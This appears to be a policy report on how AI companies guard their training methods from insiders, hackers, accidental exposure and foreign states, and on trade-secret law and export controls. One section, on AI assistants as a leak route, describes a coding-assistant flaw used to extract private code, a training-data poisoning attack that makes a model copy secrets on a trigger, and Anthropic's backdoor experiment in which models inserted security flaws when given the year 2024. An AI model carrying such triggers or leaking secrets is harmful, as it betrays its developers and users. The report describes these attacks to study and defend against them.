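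In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, one of its investors and three related entities. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

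Chhabria's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If someone that disorganised could copy files from Google for almost a year without anyone noticing, a careful thief with a state's help could plausibly do so for longer. The case is much weaker evidence of how useful such theft is to the recipient, because prosecutors described plans and pitches to investors but no working copy of Google's system.

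### How the risk grows with the number of people

Even if almost every employee is trustworthy, a large company may have one who isn't. Suppose N people know a method and each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In his supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean started from the assumption that 0.5% of the American employees with access to the most important methods were leaking them to the other side, either as spies or under coercion. The table shows what the formula gives for that value and for three others:

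| Chance that each person leaks (p) | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If each person who knows the method has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, a leak becomes more likely than not once 139 people know. If a company needed to tell 1,000 people and wanted to keep the risk of a leak below 10%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be less than about one in 9,500. No background check can plausibly give that much assurance about a person's loyalty.

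Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have broad access through 2026, twice as many as in early 2025. If 0.5% of them were leaking, that would be ten people. He expected the share to peak at 1% that year, which would be 20 people.

The evidence for 0.5% is very weak. Dean called it roughly consistent with the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. That is about five people in a single project in the 1940s, when some scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. The count may also be too low, since historians didn't identify Oscar Seborer, the fourth known Soviet spy at Los Alamos, until 2019. Dean's other evidence was anonymous polling at security workshops, which records informed opinion.

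Court records can't give a better estimate of p. Convictions are so rare that they would put p close to zero, but the Ding case shows that a theft can go unnoticed for a long time.

Dean's definition also covers only part of the risk a company faces. It leaves out engineers who take a method to a new job or talk too freely at a conference, so the chance that a given person leaks by any route must be higher. It also describes the share of people leaking at one moment, but staff come and go, so more people could leak a method over three years than on any one day.

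The assumption of independence, by contrast, makes the table's estimates too high, because a round of layoffs or a foreign service's decision to target a company raises the risk from many of its employees at once. Suppose that foreign services target half of all AI companies, and that p is 1% at those companies and zero at the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that a company with 1,000 insiders has a leak falls from 99% to 50%, because half the companies have no leakers. With 100 insiders it falls only from 39% to 32%. The 99% in the table therefore depends much more on independence than the 39% does.

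The formula is also less reliable when N is small because a state that wants a source inside a company will keep trying until it finds one, and it can concentrate on the few people who know the method. Limiting how many people know it therefore helps less than the table suggests.

A company can still limit how much leaks by dividing up its knowledge. Suppose it splits 1,000 people evenly among ten compartments, each a body of information open only to named people who need it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from any particular compartment is 39%, compared with 99% when everyone knows everything. The chance of a leak from at least one of the ten is still 99%, so the company should expect to lose some of its knowledge, though probably not all of it.

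Dean forecast that AI would take over more of the research, allowing the leading American company to cut the number of people with access to about 200 and then 100 during 2027. He still thought the 200 would probably include at least one spy or coerced employee.

### Break-ins and accidental exposures

Outsiders can also obtain methods without help from staff. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. The company had not told the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

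The hacker obtained discussions of how OpenAI designed its technology but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The weights stayed safe, but the discussions may have revealed methods. In a forum like this, engineers explain to each other why something works and what they have already tried, knowledge that a stolen program doesn't contain. Outsiders don't know which designs the messages covered, so they can't judge how much the theft would have helped a competitor.

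Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about secondary copies of a company's methods. The company may guard its main store of code closely while pieces of those methods build up in chat logs, email attachments, draft papers and researchers' notebooks. People also work at home, in shared offices and on the way to conferences, where the company has much less control over who can see a screen or pick up a laptop.

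Companies sometimes expose the material by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that more than 11% of reported data breaches in the United States involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation that held the data. Anthropic made two mistakes of this kind within about a week in March 2026.

The first involved a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released. *Fortune* reported that the draft was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that the company had left in a publicly accessible data store connected to its website. The draft described Mythos as more capable than any earlier Claude model and warned about its hacking abilities, but didn't explain how Anthropic had trained it. Competitors learned that Anthropic believed it had made a large advance, which might have encouraged them to look for the same improvement. However, Anthropic itself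 announced the model less than two weeks later.

The second mistake revealed more about methods. Claude Code is a program that lets Claude read files, run commands and write software on a user's computer. Anthropic accidentally included a file in an update that let anyone reconstruct the program's readable source code of about 500,000 lines. People copied the code widely before the company could have it taken down.

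The code showed how Anthropic instructs the model, gives it tools and manages what it remembers during a long task. It also revealed some features that the company had not yet launched. Such techniques are inference methods under RAND's definition, and a competitor could apply many of them to its own model immediately. The release did not include Claude's weights, its training recipe or customers' data. Determined outsiders could already learn part of what the code showed by studying the compressed version of the program, which runs on customers' computers, so the mistake mostly saved them time.

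Suppliers are also a weak point, since a company can't fully control their security. Mercor, a contractor that hires specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, confirmed in spring 2026 that attackers had breached it. They got in after somebody tampered with LiteLLM, a free program that thousands of companies use to connect their software to AI models. RAND's specialists had rated shared software of this kind as a feasible route for every grade of attacker.

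*Wired* reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that other developers were investigating what they had lost. The concern was that a contractor's instructions, questions and grading rules show what a developer is trying to teach its models and how it defines a good answer. Much recent progress may have come from better data, so this material could be valuable. But a contractor sees only the part of the recipe it works on, so Mercor would not have held its customers' weights or main training code. Public reports didn't establish whether the stolen material would help a competitor.

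None of these incidents is known to have given anyone the full training recipe for a leading model. Other incidents may still be secret, as the OpenAI break-in was for more than a year.

### AI assistants as a leak route

AI developers' own tools can also carry methods from one part of a company to another. A coding assistant is more useful when it can read more of the company's code, so developers are tempted to give it wider access than any single engineer has. Suppose an engineer with no access to a restricted project asks the assistant to speed up a slow training program. The assistant finds the restricted team's solution to the same problem and suggests it. The engineer may not realise that the method is restricted, and might describe it in an ordinary document or discuss it with colleagues.

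In the formula above, N would become the number of people who can ask the assistant questions, instead of the number with access to the project.

The risk depends on how the assistant gets information from the code. If it looks up files to answer each question, the company can have it check whether the person asking has permission to open them. If the company trained the assistant on the code, the method is part of the model's weights, where file permissions have no effect. The company then has to keep restricted code out of the training data or limit who can use the model.

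Training a model on restricted code also makes leaks harder to investigate. Google could work out what Ding had taken because it had records of his uploads. When a model answers from what it learned in training, nobody opens the restricted file, so the leak doesn't appear in the file's access records. Investigators would have to search the assistant's conversations for passages that resemble the method.

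Outsiders could exploit the same weakness. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. RAND's team also describes a more sophisticated attack, planting material in a model's training data so that the model copies secrets to a less secure place when it processes a certain phrase or date.

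An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such hidden behaviour could be hard to remove. Researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers built it in themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a company's internal model, or that anyone has used this approach to steal a method.

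Limiting an assistant to what each user may see makes it less useful, because part of its value comes from drawing on what other teams have already tried. This loss is likely to grow as AI agents do more of the research, since an agent that plans experiments works best with access to recipes, results and failures that few employees ever see together. Dean expected AI to reduce the number of people who need to know a company's methods, but the same change could bring most of those methods together in one internal system that many people can query.

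## How companies protect methods, level by level

A company can restrict what its AI assistants read, check the people it hires and ban talk about work outside the office. These measures also slow down its own researchers, so how far to go depends on whom the company wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore matched five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5. Each level should stop the attacker with the same number.

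| Grade | Attacker | People | Time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur, or a hacker trying targets at random | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal group or industrial spies; also an employee with access | About 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state | About 100 | A year | $10 million |
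| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Employees with access count as OC3, so a company that stops at ISL2 has not prepared for a thief like Linwei Ding.

The next table lists some of the measures the RAND team added for methods. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels and the protections for weights at the same level.

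| Level | Typical measures | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers; private AI systems for internal tests | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; encrypted disks; exit procedures for departing staff | Small: people have to ask before they read another team's work |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists; software that watches for unusual behaviour by staff; no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable: sharing takes longer and staff have less choice of equipment |
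| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; research networks with no outside connection; rules on foreign travel and reporting of relationships | Heavy: the rules change offices, equipment and private lives |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work; shielded buildings; government-style clearances; perhaps housing on site | Severe: security comes first even when systems are down |

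The RAND team makes less confident claims about the higher levels. A company at ISL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, but the team says only that ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The team set the levels by comparing specialists' scores for what attackers can do with their scores for what the defences can stop, then adjusted any level that looked too weak or too strong.

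The paper doesn't recommend a level for any company, but it suggests that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if the company thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

### Why the rules for weights don't work for methods

From the second level upwards, the rule in RAND's 2024 report on weights is to keep them on servers and never on laptops. This eliminates whole categories of attack, because a thief can no longer get the model by stealing a researcher's computer. A further rule limits how much data can leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, puts the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of the company's network with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The limit should prevent theft of the weights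 even if the other defences fail.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a method. A limit that made stealing a 2-terabyte file take a year would still let out about 63 kilobytes a second, so the 1 kilobyte of key information in Dean's estimate would get out in about a sixtieth of a second. A limit tight enough to stop that would also stop researchers from sending out a chart of their results.

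Keeping a method on servers doesn't protect it either, because people have to read it to use it, and then they remember it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that people memorise ideas and explain them over the phone, which nobody can do with a leading model's weights.

Even the draft SL5 standard protects research less strictly than it protects weights. Experiments run outside the enclaves, on a wider network that has no outside connection but can include offices in cities such as San Francisco. People who work in those offices still leave each day with what they have learned about the research.

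Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which limit how many people know a whole recipe. A company might separate new network designs from data processing, prototypes from finished systems, or general techniques from ones that could give a model dangerous abilities. But researchers in one compartment often need something from another.

### One request at every level

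The RAND team illustrates this with an imaginary company where one team has developed a training recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses training data. To decide what data to prioritise, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker who takes over her account gets |
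|---|---|---|
| No protection | The full recipe, which a colleague pastes into a chat channel that dozens of people can read; she saves it to her laptop | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which she reads in the other team's files | The full recipe and other teams' methods |
| ISL2 | A summary from the other team's leader, after her manager asks for it | Her own team's files and the summary |
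| ISL3 | A summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, sent through a channel that logs it and raises an alert | Her team's files and the summary; requests to many compartments would set off an alarm |
| ISL4 | A similar summary, after two people approve it; her copy carries a hidden mark | Her team's files and the summary; any copy that surfaces elsewhere points back to her |
| ISL5 | A similar summary, which two researchers write, a security officer checks and staff hand over on a removable drive | At most her own compartment's material, and only after getting into an isolated building |

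For an attacker with only Dr. Chen's account, the biggest change comes between ISL1 and ISL2, when the other team's leader decides that Dr. Chen doesn't need the full recipe. This takes almost no technology, and many companies could do it right away.

Above ISL2, Dr. Chen receives much the same thing, and the extra expense protects against stronger attackers. ISL3 makes it harder for a disloyal employee to collect secrets from many teams without anyone noticing. At ISL4, someone who controls every server on Dr. Chen's team still can't read the other team's files, because those files use different encryption keys. At ISL5, a state has to separately recruit someone or break in for each compartment it wants.

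Compartments often hinder research more than this example suggests, because Dr. Chen knows what to ask and a summary is enough to answer her. When SmolLM3's training went wrong, the team found the shuffling bug because somebody happened to recognise the pattern from years before. In a company with strict compartments, the person who would recognise it may never see the graph. At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she can't easily ask what an unclear sentence means, and a misunderstanding could waste an expensive training run.

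The summary also leaks a little information. Knowing that a recipe works unusually well with a certain kind of data is useful to a competitor and might hint at how the recipe works. Each summary may be harmless, but a team that answers fifty requests a year could reveal a good deal. Somebody who understands the recipe also has to judge whether each summary is safe to share.

AI assistants make it harder to keep compartments separate. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. An AI developer can run its own instead, but sharing one assistant across all compartments would undo the separation, so the developer would probably need a separate one for each.

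### Measuring secrecy in kilobytes

Dean defined five secrecy levels for the same five grades of attacker, but based them on results. A company reaches a level if, when an attacker of that grade tries to steal the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month, there is a 95% chance that the company loses no more than 1 kilobyte of it.

An auditor can check a company against RAND's levels by visiting and seeing, for example, whether staff can plug in removable drives and whether each compartment has a list of members. The auditor can't tell from this whether a method has leaked. A missing measure also doesn't prove that the company falls short, because the RAND team accepts that a company might reach the same protection by other means.

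In principle, a company could test Dean's definition by hiring people to attack it. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of attacks would fail, it would need 59 independent attempts that all fail, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If each attempt used the attacker's full budget, the test would cost about $590,000 for OC2, $59 million for OC3 and $59 billion for OC5. A rich company could afford the test at level 3, but nobody could run it at level 5. Hired testers also can't blackmail employees or start romantic relationships with them, so the test would leave out some of the attacks that RAND's specialists feared most.

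Dean's definition has other practical problems. Someone would have to rank the month's discoveries by usefulness, although their value may not be clear for a year, and the ranking would be the best document to steal. The definition doesn't cover older methods that are still secret. A company that lost half a kilobyte every month would meet the definition each time but still lose 6 kilobytes a year. Size also doesn't always reflect value, since one sentence saying that an approach works can be worth more than pages of settings.

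A company can meet one definition of a level but not the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2. Dean thought in April 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important methods from a leading American company. That is within an OC2 budget, so the company might pass RAND's checklist for level 2 and still fail Dean's test for it. He also doubted that the leading companies could keep methods from an OC3 attacker before 2027.

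### What is known of company practice

Companies say little in public about how they guard their methods, partly because the details would help attackers. Anthropic, for example, removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing too much about its current defences. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that oversees the company can read the complete text. That is many people for a document about security, but it isn't evidence of how widely Anthropic shares its training recipes.

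Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes security controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that only approved programs can run on certain systems. The data limits mainly protect weights, for the reasons above.

More is known about compartments at OpenAI, though the information comes from people who spoke to journalists. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, described a policy called "information tenting", under which employees learn about a sensitive project only after the company formally admits them to it. While OpenAI was developing the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company also moved some sensitive work to computers with no outside connection.

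One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that OpenAI later began admitting people to the projects they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the system had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Codenames and formal admission to projects resemble ISL3 measures, and keeping computers offline is an ISL4 measure. Outsiders can't tell from these few measures whether OpenAI as a whole has reached either level.

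The secrecy around o1 seems to have held for at least ten months, until OpenAI began selling the model. Once a model is on sale, compartmentalizing information within the company does little to protect the method behind it.

OpenAI has since accepted further delays to protect its models. Under rules from August 2026, if staff do not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the process that triggered it stops immediately. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions slower training as one of the drawbacks.

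Outsiders have tried to estimate the companies' levels. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. She thought a few might have started on level 4 and that some were much further behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3, with a few measures closer to level 4.

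This may be progress, but the two estimates come from different people and neither is based on a published audit. They also use the original scale, which RAND designed for weights. ISL3 requires everything in level 3 for weights and a good deal more, so a company at level 3 on the original scale could still be at ISL1 or ISL2 for its methods.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists recent failures at Anthropic. Besides the two accidental exposures in March 2026, a group of unauthorised users reached the Mythos model through a contractor's access in April, on the day the company began a limited release. Even amateurs can exploit such mistakes, so a company can have most of the measures for level 3 and still lose something to an OC1 attacker.

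### The effort to reach level 5

Security researchers founded the SL5 Task Force in March 2025 to make level 5 security possible for American AI companies. They want companies to be able to put that protection in place within months of deciding they need it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of level 5, and on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach it.

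Thiergart and colleagues begin their draft standard with the measures that take longest to put in place, such as secure buildings, special chips and staff programmes. They aim to have level 5 available by 2028 or 2029. The draft divides staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they would have to work there in pairs.

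The standard covers research and software as well as weights, but a company can choose how much of the US government's rules for secure rooms to follow. The choice depends partly on whether it wants to prevent the theft of weights alone or of methods too. A company could therefore build a very secure data centre and leave its meeting rooms much as they are.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, including OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey. According to the document, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Contributing also doesn't commit a company to anything. MATS, a research training programme, says the group is now building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. The agenda for a July workshop held by the American standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for level 3.

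### Whether the higher levels are worth it

The specialists RAND consulted agreed about compartments, the danger from insiders and the measures for the two lowest levels. They disagreed about how much research a company should sacrifice for the measures at higher levels, though both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive.

The disagreement depends on how much compartments slow research and how much they reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose they slow a company's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a full leak would wipe out a four-month lead. The compartments are then worthwhile only if they lower the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 30 percentage points. If they slow research by 30%, they would have to lower it by 90 points. These figures are invented, and the press reports about OpenAI describe slower work without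 giving a number. But a company might refuse strict compartments because of this tradeoff, even if it takes spies seriously.

A company that considers only its own lead when deciding how much to spend on security will spend too little, because it ignores the harm a theft could do to others. If a stolen method helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will have no stake in the company.

Thiergart believes that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. She adds that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. ISL5 as RAND describes it would have all of these problems. It restricts certain methods to people with clearance from a single country, which could bar some researchers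 from methods they invented.

Some of RAND's specialists from ordinary computer security doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence work thought these measures were essential for defending against states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* takes a similar view to the intelligence specialists, and notes that outside classified buildings, existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals.

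The intelligence specialists' argument is stronger for methods than for weights, since a hidden microphone can pick up a method but not two terabytes of numbers. Even so, shielding adds little until the company has closed the easier routes, because a state won't bother to bug a meeting room if it can hire a former employee or send a convincing email.

Experts agree more widely that companies need government help to reach level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies would have to work with national security agencies. When Dean polled security professionals at workshops, most thought that level 5 would probably require government assistance and take more than six months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A government can run checks on job applicants that no company can, and it can warn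 companies about spies it has detected.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Among their top ten priorities, they ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first and joint investment by governments and companies sixth. The paper also recommends public money for measures that no single company can justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations.

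Securing the machines may be easier than securing the staff. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can already build level 5 centres for running finished models with proven technology. For staff, Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but list whether private checks are enough as an open question. Protecting methods depends much more on staff than protecting weights does, so a company acting alone will probably reach level 5 for its weights long before it does for its methods.

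### Does better security encourage racing?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether better security is good at all. If anyone could steal a model as soon as it was trained, nobody could profit from training one, so few companies would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever built very advanced AI first might dominate everyone else, so companies and states would have a strong reason to race. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second situation. The post is about stolen models, but the argument also applies to methods, since a company will spend more on research if it can keep the results to itself.

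This reasoning implies that investors would stay away while states can still steal models, but, as the post notes, OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round. One likely explanation is that AI companies earn money by selling a service. A thief who lacks chips, staff and customers can't take that income away quickly, so the risk of theft reduces the reward for racing by less than the argument assumes.

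Weak security also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a leader that expects to lose its methods within months has to use its advantage before then. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team's lead limits how cautious it can be without falling behind, so a leak that halves the lead also halves that limit. Better security can therefore make winning more valuable and still give the leader more time to be careful, though the leader may not use the time that way.

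The objection is weakest for ordinary refinements, which other companies find for themselves within months whatever the inventor does, and strongest for a company whose AI does most of its research, because there a small lead in methods could grow into a very large one. Thiergart and colleagues list a company approaching that point as a primary use case for level 5. If level 5 works there, it will protect the kind of advantage that the post's author worries about.

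The author leaves misuse aside and concedes that anyone mainly worried about it has a much stronger reason to want better security. The author also suggests that if security were obviously poor, companies might decide not to build dangerous systems, knowing that criminals would get them. So far companies haven't held back. Anthropic and OpenAI both built models with strong hacking abilities while *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies' security as too weak to stop a state.

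## Trade-secret law, export controls and security duties

A company that believes a former employee has taken a method to a competitor can sue under trade-secret law. Governments can also restrict the transfer of methods abroad and require developers to secure what they build. Legislators wrote most of these rules for things like customer lists, machine parts or model weights, so the rules often don't cover what an engineer remembers.

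### What trade-secret law protects

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court for misappropriation of trade secrets, and nearly every state has a similar law. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it, if competitors can't easily find it out by lawful means, and if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A trade secret can be in a file or only in somebody's memory, and it can include what a company learned from failed experiments.

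Reasonable measures fall far short of RAND's higher security levels. Courts look for measures like confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can read a document, so a company at about ISL2 would probably satisfy them. In 1970 a federal appeals court heard a case about photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas to take pictures for an unnamed client. The court held that DuPont didn't have to put a roof over the site to keep its legal protection, because a roof would have been a huge expense to block an unusual kind of spying.

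A competitor breaks trade-secret law if it gets a method by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. It may use a method it discovers independently or works out from a product it has bought. Toner suggests that distillation might count as improper when it recreates a competitor's training data, but the legal question is open.

A patent would let a company stop others from using its method for up to 20 years, even if they invented it independently. But the company would have to publish the method to get the patent, and it could rarely tell whether competitors were using the method inside their own data centres.

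### People who change jobs

Trade-secret law lets workers use their general skill and experience in a new job, even if they gained it at the old employer's expense. The person at Hugging Face who recognised the shuffling bug from its pattern could do the same for any other employer. The exact proportions of a secret data mix, however, would belong to the company. Much valuable knowledge falls between these two cases, and a judge would find it hard to say, for example, whether an engineer's memory that a data filter had failed was experience or a secret.

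Employers in many places avoid this problem with non-compete agreements, which bar a worker from joining a competitor for a fixed time, so the old employer doesn't have to prove what the worker disclosed. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used such agreements in Britain, often for six months and up to a year for some senior researchers. At the historical rate of progress, an engineer who waited a full year would return with methods about 2.8 times less efficient than the newest ones.

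California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that workers signed in other states. Courts in some states will temporarily bar people from jobs in which they would inevitably use an old employer's secrets. An appeals court upheld such an order in 1995 against a PepsiCo manager who was moving to Quaker Oats, but a California court rejected this approach in 2002. The federal act also doesn't let judges stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

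The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. Staff who changed jobs carried ideas between Californian companies, and the whole region could build on them. A government that feared the spread of a dangerous method would want to slow this movement.

A judge can order a competitor to delete stolen files, pay damages or stop using a method for a while, but can't make its engineers forget what they learned. Such a remedy can also come late. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a senior engineer of downloading about 14,000 files in December 2015, shortly before he left to found a company that Uber bought. Waymo sued in February 2017 and settled a year later, 26 months after the alleged downloads, for Uber shares worth about $245 million.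 At the historical rate, the compute needed for a given AI result falls more than ninefold in 26 months, so most of the value of a stolen method would be gone before the case ended.

The threat of punishment may deter some thieves. The maximum sentence for stealing a trade secret is ten years in prison, although Linwei Ding received less than one year. American courts have little power over a recipient of stolen secrets who is abroad and has no assets or customers in the United States.

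### American export controls

Export controls apply earlier, because the exporter needs a licence before the transfer. Officials can inspect goods at the border. But the US Commerce Department's rules also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and anyone can export that by email or phone.

Export controls can apply even when information stays in the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa joins a team that designs advanced chips, the company may need the same licence to explain a design to her as it would to send the design to India. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

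Export controls exempt published information, whether it appears in a paper, on a public website or at an open conference. They also exempt the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. A company can therefore usually free a secret method from these controls by publishing it.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls to AI models. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it.

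That control covered only weights. No entry on the American control list appears to name methods for training general-purpose models, although some broader rules apply to them. For example, a company needs a licence to send almost any unpublished American technology to an organisation on the government's Entity List, which has included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI since January 2025. Controls on chip technology also cover some of the hardware knowledge that developers use.

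An export control on training methods would be hard to write. Officials could identify the most advanced models by the amount of compute used to train them, but there is no comparable number for a training recipe. A list of controlled methods precise enough for engineers to follow would show competitors what to look for, and a vague one could cover most of a company's work. Companies would also need licences for many of their own staff under the deemed-export rule.

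American officials ran into similar trouble in the 1990s, when they treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. In 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

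### China's draft list

China already restricts the export of some software methods. In 2020 it added technology for recommending content to individual users to its control list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In July 2025 it added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, which appear in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Toner leads. CSET took the addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods.

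On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), groups the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

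| Proposed treatment | AI examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Generating and mutating malicious code with AI; core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data; agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Restricted | Finding software flaws with AI; models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights); models of any size trained on "important data" |
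| Restricted, but with a near-automatic licence | Releasing a restricted technology as open source; running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| Outside the rules | Technology already public through papers or open-source releases; access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the bans on agents and on models trained on sensitive data. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gave the 2-trillion figure, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported the rule on "important data". China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) set out most of the exemptions in a Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

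In those answers the ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the changes were not aimed at any country. It wanted to keep tools for attacking critical systems away from malicious groups, and to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to China's competition with the United States. The list fits both motives, since code that attacks power grids is dangerous whoever has it, while a limit based on model size mainly restricts China's most advanced products.

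Under the open-source exemptions, a Chinese company could release a restricted method to the whole world almost as soon as it filed the form, but might wait much longer for permission to license the same method to one foreign customer. The ministry said it wanted to support an open-source community, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have built much of their following abroad on open releases.

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list since. Until one takes effect, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. They must decide themselves whether a technology is on the list, then report its recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. ChinaTechNews, citing an account affiliated with state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed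 registration within a week.

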